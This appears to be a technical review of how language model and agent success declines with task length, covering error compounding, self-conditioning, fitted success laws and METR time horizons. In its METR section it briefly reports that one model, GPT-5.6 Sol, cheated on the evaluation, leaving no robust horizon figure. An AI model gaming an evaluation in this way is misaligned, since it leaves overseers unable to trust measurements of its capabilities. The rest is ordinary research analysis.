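In *Logical Phase Transitions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models for collapses in accuracy on formal logic problems. Each problem gave a set of premises and asked whether a statement was true, false or uncertain, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Most of the models were small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, and the largest was DeepSeek V3.1. Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy stays fairly stable over some ranges of difficulty but drops sharply over one or two "critical intervals". They liken this to ice melting and water boiling, a comparison that a later section examines.

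The difficulty score is based on the logical structure of each problem. Each "and" or "or" adds 1 point. Each negation, quantifier (such as "all" or "some"), and reasoning step adds 2. Each "if" statement adds 3, and each "one or the other but not both" adds 3.5. The score is the square root of the total. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models as difficulty rises from group 1 to group 9.

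| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 95% | 82% | 84% | 79% | 70% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 85% | 75% | 60% | 54% | 37% | 39% | 37% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95% | 91% | 87% | 83% | 70% | 70% | 59% | 54% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95% | 86% | 87% | 78% | 72% | 60% | 48% | 47% | 47% |

Most of these curves seem to fall gradually rather than suddenly. The largest drop between neighbouring groups for any of the 16 models is 25 points, for Qwen3-14B between groups 6 and 7. Qwen2.5-7B declines from the first group and reaches roughly the level of guessing by the sixth. DeepSeek V3.1 is still well above guessing in the hardest group. The published scores are averages, so they might hide sharper drops on individual types of problem.

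The difficulty scale also affects how steep the drops look. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights that gave the strongest correlation between difficulty and accuracy on a separate set of problems. They chose the square root partly for the same reason, though it strengthened the correlation only from −0.391 to −0.399. Choosing a scale this way probably did not create the drops, since this kind of correlation is strongest when accuracy falls in a straight line. But it means distances along the scale have no independent meaning. A step from 2 to 3 on the final score covers 5 points of the original total, while a step from 8 to 9 covers 17. Plotted against the original total, a drop near the hard end would look about three times less steep relative to one near the easy end.

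The score captures more than the length of a problem. Among problems with about 14 to 18 premises, accuracy again fell fairly evenly as the score rose, from 78% to 67%, then 62%, then 50%. This is good evidence that complicated logical structure makes problems harder.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to delay the collapse until problems were harder. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems of increasing difficulty and had it reason step by step. Both changes raised accuracy, but they report that the critical intervals stayed in the same place, and they interpret this as a sign of an intrinsic limit. That conclusion depends on accuracy dropping suddenly. If accuracy declines gradually, raising it at every level of difficulty also means that problems must be harder before the model falls below any given score. With step-by-step reasoning, the training raised accuracy on the hardest band of problems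 from 39.4% to 46.8%, so the model could handle somewhat harder problems at the same success rate.

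## How do errors build up when a model repeats one simple step?

A model solving a puzzle has to choose each move and carry it out. Several research groups have removed the choice by asking models to repeat one easy operation many times. Success on most of these tasks falls faster than exponential decay, and the groups explain this in different ways.

### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the tester named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The model had all the knowledge it needed and the tester decided the order of the steps, so any failure must have come from carrying out those steps.

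In one experiment, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters were told to answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. The models were also nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of them. Accuracy fell when they had to keep a running total, and fell faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

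Sinha and colleagues also measured accuracy turn by turn. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This accuracy would have stayed level if the error rate were constant, but it fell as the conversation went on.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A model's accuracy can fall during a long conversation because the context gets longer and because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier answer was correct, the smaller models did worse than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose.

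The paper calls this second effect self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors once its context contains its own earlier errors. It suggests that the effect comes from training. Language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. Making models larger helped with the effect of length but not with self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but still lost accuracy as errors were added.

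*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) found the same effect in a task with no running total. The model had to replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G). The researchers added or corrected errors in the model's partial answer, then had it generate a later letter again. Errors anywhere in the answer had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten letters, and adding errors did more harm than removing them did good.

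A wrong value can also persist without causing any new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records and number each one. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's own record. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number, so every later number was wrong even though each step was correct by Sinha and colleagues' turn-by-turn measure. When Serval put a reminder of the true number before each record, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

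### Does thinking remove the effect?

Sinha and colleagues repeated the edited-history experiment with Qwen3's thinking mode on. In this mode, the model writes out its working before each answer, and the working is deleted before the next turn. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

One possible reason is that reasoning models are trained to reach correct answers, not just likely continuations. Another is that the models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Removing older turns from the context also helped a model without a thinking mode, which supports the second explanation. Asking standard models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning, but in that test the earlier reasoning, including any mistakes, stayed in the context.

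Even with thinking, models can be misled by some kinds of earlier mistakes. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models a failed attempt at a problem and told them to check it before writing their own solution. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The accuracy of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro barely changed, at about 88% and 99%. On most of the other tests, telling the models that the attempt was wrong did not restore their accuracy. The two studies' results may differ because a failed solution contains an argument the model can follow, whereas an old running total is only a number.

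Thinking also greatly increases how many steps a model can complete in one reply. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once, asked only for the final total, and searched for the longest list each model could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Standard models that had to answer immediately could handle at most six words. The results for reasoning models date from 2025.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate, if constant |
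|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

A model could in principle add a list of numbers in any order, or many at once, so these counts may not measure how long a chain of dependent steps it can follow. Sinha and colleagues therefore ran a similar test with matrix products, where the order matters. Here too, thinking made a large difference.

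They also read notes on failed runs from three benchmarks to look for self-conditioning in ordinary agent work. They judged that about 20% of failures in one benchmark, 33% in another and 48% in the third resembled it, typically because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. These are rough estimates, since whether a step in such a task was wrong is often a matter of opinion.

### What makes a success curve steeper than exponential?

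Self-conditioning cannot by itself make the success curve for the running sum steeper. A run counts as a success only as long as it contains no mistakes, so the curve depends only on the error rate when all earlier answers are correct. Self-conditioning determines how much goes wrong after the first mistake. It matters more when a task gives partial credit or lets the model recover, and it could affect a reasoning model that has to correct mistakes in its reasoning.

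Correlation between errors does not make success fall faster with task length. Suppose a task has two steps and each goes wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, 81% of runs are perfect. If the two steps always go wrong together, 90% are, because the errors fall in fewer runs. For success to fall faster than exponentially, the error rate per step has to rise as the task gets longer.

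The chance of a mistake at each step can rise simply because later steps are harder. In Serval's ledger, the model also had to flag any code it had seen before. Its chance of making a first mistake in this flagging rose from 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The increase came partly from codes last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could only appear late in the ledger, and partly from new codes that the model wrongly flagged as repeats. The model did not get worse at recognising codes it had last seen 5 or 40 steps earlier.

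*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues that the usual exponential calculation is too pessimistic because only 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context, and mistakes concentrate in those tokens. But if those tokens are a fixed share of the text and go wrong independently, success still decays exponentially, though more slowly.

### Letters, sums and Pauli strings

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured success curves for three repetitive tasks. In the simplest, the model replaces each letter of a string with the next letter of the alphabet, returning to A after Z. The model can handle each letter separately. The second is adding two numbers of equal length, where the model has to carry digits.

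The third is multiplying Pauli strings, which are rows of the symbols I, X, Y and Z used in quantum mechanics. The model multiplies two rows position by position using a fixed table. Some products also contribute a factor of *i* or −*i*, where *i* is the square root of −1, and the model must combine these into one overall factor.

The models could not run code, and an answer counted only if all of it was correct, including the overall factor in Pauli answers. The letter task here uses a 13-letter alphabet. The table gives the length at which each model's fitted success rate is 50%.

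| Task | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter shifting | 167 | 55 | 21 | 16 | 10 |
| Addition | not tested | 73 | 344 | 244 | 79 |
| Pauli strings | not tested | not tested | 89 | not tested | 32 |

A model's limit on one task does little to predict its limit on another. Grok 4 lasted more than twice as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro at letter shifting, but Gemini lasted almost five times as long at addition.

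Exponential decay fitted badly on all 19 curves, each of which covers one model on one version of a task. Hou and colleagues compared formulas using a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A gap of 10 points usually counts as strong evidence, and the smallest gap here was 35. They propose this law instead:

success = exp(−*b* *N* *a*^(*N* − 1))

*N* is the length of the task, *b* is the error rate per step on very short tasks, and *a* is the factor by which that rate grows with each extra step. If *a* is 1, the law becomes ordinary exponential decay. The fitted values of *a* run from 1.003 to 1.10, but even small growth compounds. With *b* = 0.001 and *a* = 1.02, the success rate is 96% at 25 steps, 88% at 50, 50% at 99 and 6% at 150. A constant error rate of 0.001 would give about 86% at 150 steps.

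Hou and colleagues define the "accuracy cliff", the length at which success collapses, in two ways. Their reported figures use the length at which success is 50%. They also give an approximate formula, 1 + ln(1/*b*)/ln(*a*), for the length at which the error rate per step reaches 1. In the example above, this formula gives 350 steps, where success is effectively zero, so the 50% point is more useful.

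These cliffs vary widely in steepness. The 90-to-10 ratios from the fitted curves range from about 3 to about 14, compared with 22 for exponential decay.

Hou and colleagues also tested their law against three others that allow a faster-than-exponential fall. The stretched exponential, exp(−(*N*/*N*₀)^*g*), fitted best on 14 curves, their own law on three and a logistic curve on two. A law with a squared term, exp(−*uN* − *vN*²), never fitted best. They conclude that they cannot pick one of the four laws from these data. The choice changes the 50% length by only 6% for a typical curve and 15% at most.

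The poor fit of exponential decay rules out a constant error rate but not independent errors, so it doesn't justify their inference that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. Their own law would also hold if every step in a task of length *N* failed independently, at a rate that depends on *N*.

The experiment's design makes the cause harder to identify. Each prompt contained ten problems, so adding one letter to every problem added about ten letters to the reply. The answers within a reply also tended to succeed or fail together, especially for Pauli strings, which suggests that something about a whole reply affects every answer in it. Hou and colleagues allowed for this correlation in their margins of error.

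They also asked models to split Pauli strings into parts and multiply each part separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 50% length rose from about 80 to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. This is good evidence that its error rate depends on how much it does at once, because with a constant error rate, the parts' success rates would multiply to the original rate and splitting would make no difference. *LEAD* reports that isolating steps improved reliability more than cutting down the context did, so a shorter context may not be the only reason splitting helps.

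### Small errors of attention that cross a threshold

*A model of errors in transformers*, by Suvrat Raju of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind, derives the curve from a possible cause in attention. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much weight a language model gives each earlier token when it produces the next one.

Each step of a repetitive task depends on only a few tokens. A step in adding two numbers, for example, uses one digit from each number and a carry. Raju and Netrapalli assume that models also give a little weight to irrelevant tokens. These small errors add up over the context and move the model's internal result away from the right value. The model outputs the token nearest to that result, so its output stays correct until the total error crosses a threshold.

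They assume that the largest push in a run varies from problem to problem according to a normal distribution in each of several directions, and that its typical size grows with the length of the task. Accuracy is then the probability that the largest push stays below the threshold:

accuracy = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*r* *c*^(2α))) / Γ(*q*/2)

- *c* is the length of the task, such as the number of digits or moves.
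- *r* is the noise rate. A higher value shifts the whole curve towards shorter tasks.
- *q* is the number of directions in which the push can go, which Raju and Netrapalli relate to the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one.
- α sets how fast the push grows with length. It is ½ if the small errors are unrelated and 1 if they all push the same way. Raju and Netrapalli set it to 1, so *r* and *q* are the only two parameters they fit.
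- Γ(*x*), the gamma function, is the integral of *t*^(*x* − 1)e^(−*t*) from zero to infinity. γ(*x*, *y*), the incomplete gamma function, is the same integral stopped at *y*. Dividing one by the other gives a number between 0 and 1.

The formula is simplest when *q* is 2. Γ(1) is 1 and γ(1, *y*) is 1 − e^(−*y*), so with α = 1 accuracy is 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)). Accuracy is 90% when 1/(*rc*²) = ln 10, or about 2.303, and 10% when 1/(*rc*²) = ln(10/9), or about 0.105. Since *c* is squared, the 90-to-10 ratio is the square root of 2.303/0.105, or about 4.7. The curve gets steeper as *q* rises, with the ratio falling from about 13 when *q* is 1 to 3.3 when it is 3 and 1.6 when it is 14.

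On very long tasks, accuracy falls surprisingly slowly. When *y* is small, γ(*q*/2, *y*) is close to *y*^(*q*/2) divided by *q*/2. Since *y* is proportional to *c*^(−2α), accuracy is proportional to *c*^(−α*q*), or *c*^(−*q*) when α is 1. The paper's main text gives the exponent as −2α*q*, but this appears to be a mistake, because the expansion in its appendix gives −α*q*. When *q* is 2 and α is 1, accuracy is 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)), which approaches 1/(*rc*²) on long tasks and so confirms the appendix's exponent. Doubling the length of such a task then divides accuracy by 4, whereas the exponent in the main text would divide it by 16.

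### How well does the formula fit?

Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. The tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of simple formulas, finding the best subset of a list, the Tower of Hanoi, multiplication, and three kinds of addition. Their formula fitted most of the 24 curves well but was slightly off in some.

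One of the good fits was for the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi test from the previous section, in which models followed an explicit rule for a set number of moves. The fitted curve puts Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at 90% for about 80 moves and 10% for about 262. At a constant error rate, accuracy would not have fallen to 10% until about 1,750 moves. Slips in execution are still the likely cause of this collapse, but they become more frequent as the list of moves gets longer. The prompt stayed about the same length throughout, so longer input does not explain the increase.

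The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would make its errors erratic. When they told it to follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, the formula fitted. This supports their explanation but limits the theory to cases where a model keeps to one method. Hou and colleagues tested the same model on addition using different prompts and fitted a curve with a 50% length of 344 digits.

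The fitted values of *q* are hard to interpret as a number of directions. On the chain of formulas, *q* was about 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 for DeepSeek-R1 and 14 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although all three chose from the same possible answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's addition with a fixed procedure, *q* was only 0.56. The formula may therefore fit partly because changing *q* changes the steepness of the curve, whatever the cause of the errors.

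Changing the prompt gave some direct support for the role of attention. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each number as a polynomial before multiplying, which labels every digit with its place and should make the right digit easier to find. According to the fitted parameters, the length at which the model succeeded half the time rose from about 8 digits to about 17. But the new prompt also changed the calculation method and told the model to check its work carefully, so better attention may not explain all of the gain.

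### Telling the explanations apart

All three groups believe that errors within a run are related, and reject the idea that models make independent errors at a constant rate. The edited histories are the best evidence that errors are related, because the researchers changed earlier answers and observed the effect on later ones. The success curves are weaker evidence, since a rising rate of independent errors could also produce them.

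The groups disagree about how the errors are related. In self-conditioning, a mistake in the model's context makes the next one more likely. In Raju and Netrapalli's theory, the same flaw in attention affects the whole run, so errors can be related even if earlier mistakes never appear in the context. Hou and colleagues don't commit to a mechanism, but they offer an analogy with magnetic materials, which a later section examines.

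The theories also predict different success rates on very long tasks. The table compares three curves that start from 90% success at 66 steps. The threshold curve is Raju and Netrapalli's formula with *q* = 2 and *r* = 0.0001. The squared curve is exp(−*vN*²), a special case of two of the laws that Hou and colleagues tested, with *v* chosen so that it also gives 10% at 308 steps.

| Steps | Exponential decay | Threshold curve | Squared curve |
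|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95% | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 66 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 120 | 83% | 50% | 71% |
| 308 | 61% | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 1% | less than one in a billion |

Both steep curves have a 90-to-10 ratio of 4.7, so that ratio cannot distinguish them. A thousand attempts at 1,000 steps would distinguish them easily, because we would expect about ten successes from one and none from the other. Testers rarely make many attempts at tasks that a model almost always fails, but those attempts would be the most informative. The problems would have to be equally difficult, because a few unusually easy ones could also produce occasional successes.

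Existing data cannot settle the question. Raju and Netrapalli found that setting α to ½ fitted about as well as setting it to 1, but the two values predict different accuracy on long tasks. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the chain of formulas, doubling the length of a very long task would halve accuracy if α is 1 and divide it by about 3.6 if α is ½.

Amit and colleagues found that when they held the share of earlier errors fixed, accuracy fell as the answer got longer, but 95% of that fall had occurred by about 67 letters. If the error rate levels off in the same way when there are no earlier errors, the chance of a fully correct answer would fall faster than exponentially at first, then exponentially.

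Running the same problem many times would test the mechanism more directly. In Raju and Netrapalli's theory, the size of the push depends on the problem, so a model should solve some long problems almost every time and fail others almost every time. If slips occur at random, all problems of the same length should have similar success rates. The difference would be less clear for reasoning models, because their reasoning varies from run to run.

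Another test would compare a 50-letter answer with the first 50 letters of a 300-letter answer. If errors depend only on how much the model has already written, the two should be equally accurate. If the first 50 letters of the longer answer are less accurate, the length of the whole task must matter, and correcting the model's earlier mistakes would not be enough to prevent the decline.

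## How does agents' success fall as tasks get longer?

Real tasks such as fixing a bug or training a small model have no agreed number of steps, so testers usually measure their length by how long a person takes to do them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured this way, at which it predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The time horizon is not how long the agent can work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

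### How METR fits the curve

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, or estimates the time if it has no reliable measurements. Agents attempt each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.

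METR fits this curve to each agent's results:

success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

- *t* is the time a person needs for the task.
- *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives ½.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls. Doubling the length of the task divides the odds of success (successes per failure) by 2^β.

This is a logistic (S-shaped) curve when plotted against the logarithm of task length. The agent succeeds at rate *p* on tasks of length *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/β).

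GPT-5's success rate, for example, falls gradually as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its original horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a slope of about 0.8, which puts the 90% horizon at about 9 minutes and the 10% horizon at about 34 hours. The ratio of the 10% horizon to the 90% horizon is about 220, ten times the ratio for exponential decay.

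GPT-5 is not unusual. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, or about 0.87 in the formula above. At that slope, the 90-to-10 ratio is about 160.

### How certain are the horizons?

In March 2026, METR published a note on how much its results depend on modelling choices. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and attributes its width to the suite having few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

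The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them, and these failures flatten the whole fitted curve. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the changed results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

METR also fitted about ten other curves to the same results. Reasonable choices changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. A logistic curve with the same slope for every agent best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, but several other shapes did almost as well. The data are therefore weak evidence about the exact shape of the curve.

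The choice of tasks matters more. Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total, mainly because it did very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, when METR moved to its current suite.

The human completion times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and it has measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. These errors flatten the curve, because tasks recorded as the same length differ in true length. When METR tried to correct for them, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to about 7.6 hours and its 80% horizon rose slightly. The implied 90-to-10 ratio fell from about 1,600 to 300, though METR stresses that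 the correction is very uncertain.

METR ignores people's failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including them raises agents' time horizons by 28–47%.

The time a task takes people may also be an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. An agent's success curve could therefore flatten in places because of the choice of tasks rather than how the agent fails.

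METR's suite of 228 tasks has too few long ones to measure newer models reliably. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only 5 of the tasks are that long, and METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It gave no robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In METR's report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

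### Do agents have a half-life?

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simpler curve, based on a constant hazard rate. An agent that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. Its success rate would then decay exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon would be a half-life. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks should succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks.

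Success would decay exponentially with task length if a task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them were fatal. Exponential decay would also suggest that agents rarely recover from mistakes. Ord found that it fitted METR's original data about as well as the logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two, but he did not test the fit formally. Under exponential decay, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, it was about a quarter (15 minutes against 59).

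Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026 after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. It can be written as

success = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, the success rate decays exponentially with task length. If *k* is below 1, the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer, and if it is above 1, the hazard rate rises. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that *k* was clearly below 1 for every model and usually around 0.6. At that value, the hazard rate falls by about 24% each time task length doubles. Newer models had lower hazard rates at every length, but *k* barely changed.

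Estimates of high reliability depend heavily on the choice of curve. The table shows what each curve implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, using METR's average slope for the logistic curve.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 90% horizon | 80% horizon | 10% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.7 minutes | 18 minutes | 39 minutes | 6.6 hours |
| Logistic | 36 seconds | 9 minutes | 24 minutes | 25 hours |
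| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 6 seconds | 5 minutes | 18 minutes | 15 hours |

An agent whose hazard rate falls during a task does better on very long tasks than exponential decay predicts, but worse on very short ones. The Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon here is a sixth of the logistic estimate, and Ord cites a 20-fold gap. The logistic curve fits the data slightly better overall, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data. He concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

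More data of the same kind would not answer the question. An agent would have to pass about 300 short tasks without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its success rate was at least 99%. One reason METR doesn't report 99% horizons is that a few broken tasks would distort them.

For people, Hamilton's estimate of *k* was only 0.37. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. This may be because people are better at correcting their mistakes. But the human results also combine people of different ability, and Ord pointed out in 2025 that the success rate of such a group would fall more slowly than exponentially even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

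METR's data record whether agents passed tasks of different lengths, but not when they failed. A falling hazard rate therefore means that agents do better on long tasks than we would expect from their results on shorter ones. It doesn't mean that an agent four hours into a task has become less likely to make a mistake, so the phrase "as a task goes on" in Ord's title is stronger than the data support.

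### Two studies that report a faster decline

Khanal and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Beyond pass@1*, that success falls faster than exponentially. They gave 396 tasks to ten open models and analysed 23,392 runs. Average success was 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes, 59.8% on those of five to thirty minutes, 50.5% on those of thirty minutes to two hours, and 52.1% on longer tasks.

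These averages don't support Khanal and colleagues' conclusion. They assume that each group's tasks are about twice as long as those in the group before. Exponential decay would then predict success rates of 58%, 36% and 26% for the last three groups, based on the actual score in each preceding group. Actual success was higher each time. The real gaps in length are probably larger, which widens the difference between predicted and actual success. If typical tasks in the second and third groups take 12 minutes and an hour, exponential decay predicts about 8% for the third group, compared with an actual score of 50.5%.

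The success rates of some models, including Mistral Nemo, fell faster than predicted at first. Khanal and colleagues attribute such results to correlated errors, but correlation alone increases the number of runs without mistakes.

Their other results suggest that longer tasks are often harder from the beginning. GLM-4.5 Air failed to finish even the first subtask in 1% of its runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%. These runs failed before errors had much chance to accumulate, even though the first subtask was meant to be the easiest.

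The time a task takes a person was also a poor guide to how many steps an agent needed. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 68.2% of web research runs but 12.1% of software runs.

The test conditions may explain some failures on long tasks. Khanal and colleagues limited each run to 120,000 tokens of input and either 50 or 70 steps (the paper gives both figures). They expected the longest tasks to take up to 60 steps, so a 50-step limit could have cut some runs short. They also tried giving agents a notepad for important observations, but on tasks over thirty minutes it lowered the scores of six models and made little difference to the other four.

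Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* offers better evidence of a fast decline because its tasks have countable steps. It covers 10,664 runs by nine older or smaller models on four types of task: updating account balances, tracking a variable, editing a string, and following a hidden chain of links. Exponential decay fitted best in 28 of the 36 model-task pairings, and the other eight had thresholds.

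The hidden chain produced the steepest falls. The last column shows what exponential decay would predict at 16 links from the score at eight.

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links | Predicted at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% | under 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
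| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Average | 80% | 64% | 29% | 10% | 8% |

Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B did much worse at 16 links than exponential decay predicts. DeepSeek-V3's shortfall could be due to chance, given the small number of trials. The average across models is close to the prediction, even though several of them fell off sharply at different lengths.

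The results are less uniform than Mittal describes. Mittal writes that eight of the nine models were at or near the maximum with two links, but the table shows seven. Mittal also writes that every model collapsed from near-perfect success, but two models never came close to that, and Qwen2.5-7B did better with 16 links than with four or eight.

Mittal also reports that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard rate. But agents rarely recovered after a first error, so many later steps were wrong because of earlier ones. Accuracy would therefore fall even if the chance of a first error stayed constant. Self-conditioning, the tendency of errors in the context to cause more errors, could also contribute.

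### Steps or context?

Longer tasks usually have longer contexts, so Mittal tried to separate their effects on every task type except the hidden chain. In the standard version, the model received one instruction per turn and could see the whole conversation. Another version used the same number of turns but showed the model only recent turns and a summary of the current state. A third put all the instructions in a single turn.

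In the standard version, each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64. The multiplier was 0.50 with the shortened history and 0.67 with everything in one turn. The one-turn multiplier was not significantly different from the standard version's, although success was lower throughout. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, rather than the length of the context, drives the decline.

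The experiment gives good evidence that cutting an agent's history can do harm. It is weaker evidence that context length does not matter, because shortening the history also removed information the model might have needed. A cleaner test would keep the number of steps the same and add irrelevant text.

### How mixed tasks can reconcile the findings

METR's data imply that the hazard rate falls with task length, while in many of Mittal's curves it stays constant or rises. Both can be right, because METR averages over many different tasks.

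Suppose an agent faces two equally common kinds of task and has a constant hazard rate on each. Its half-life is one hour on the first kind and 16 hours on the second.

| Task length | One-hour half-life | 16-hour half-life | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 16 hours | under 0.01% | 50% | 25% |

If the average success rate decayed exponentially, it would fall from 73% at one hour to 28% at four hours and less than 1% at 16. It actually falls much more slowly. At first, failures come mostly from the harder kind of task. By four hours, 93% of the remaining successes are on the easier kind, so the average hazard rate approaches the lower rate for those tasks. It drops from about 0.6% per minute to 0.07%, even though the rate for each kind of task does not fall.

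A Weibull curve through the average success rates at one hour and 16 hours has a *k* of about 0.53, close to Hamilton's estimates for agents. The 90-to-10 ratio is about 124 for the average but 22 for each kind of task. Errors in the measured human completion times also lower the estimate of *k*. METR's correction for Opus 4.6 implies that *k* rises from about 0.5 to 0.66, so some of the apparent fall in the hazard rate may be measurement error.

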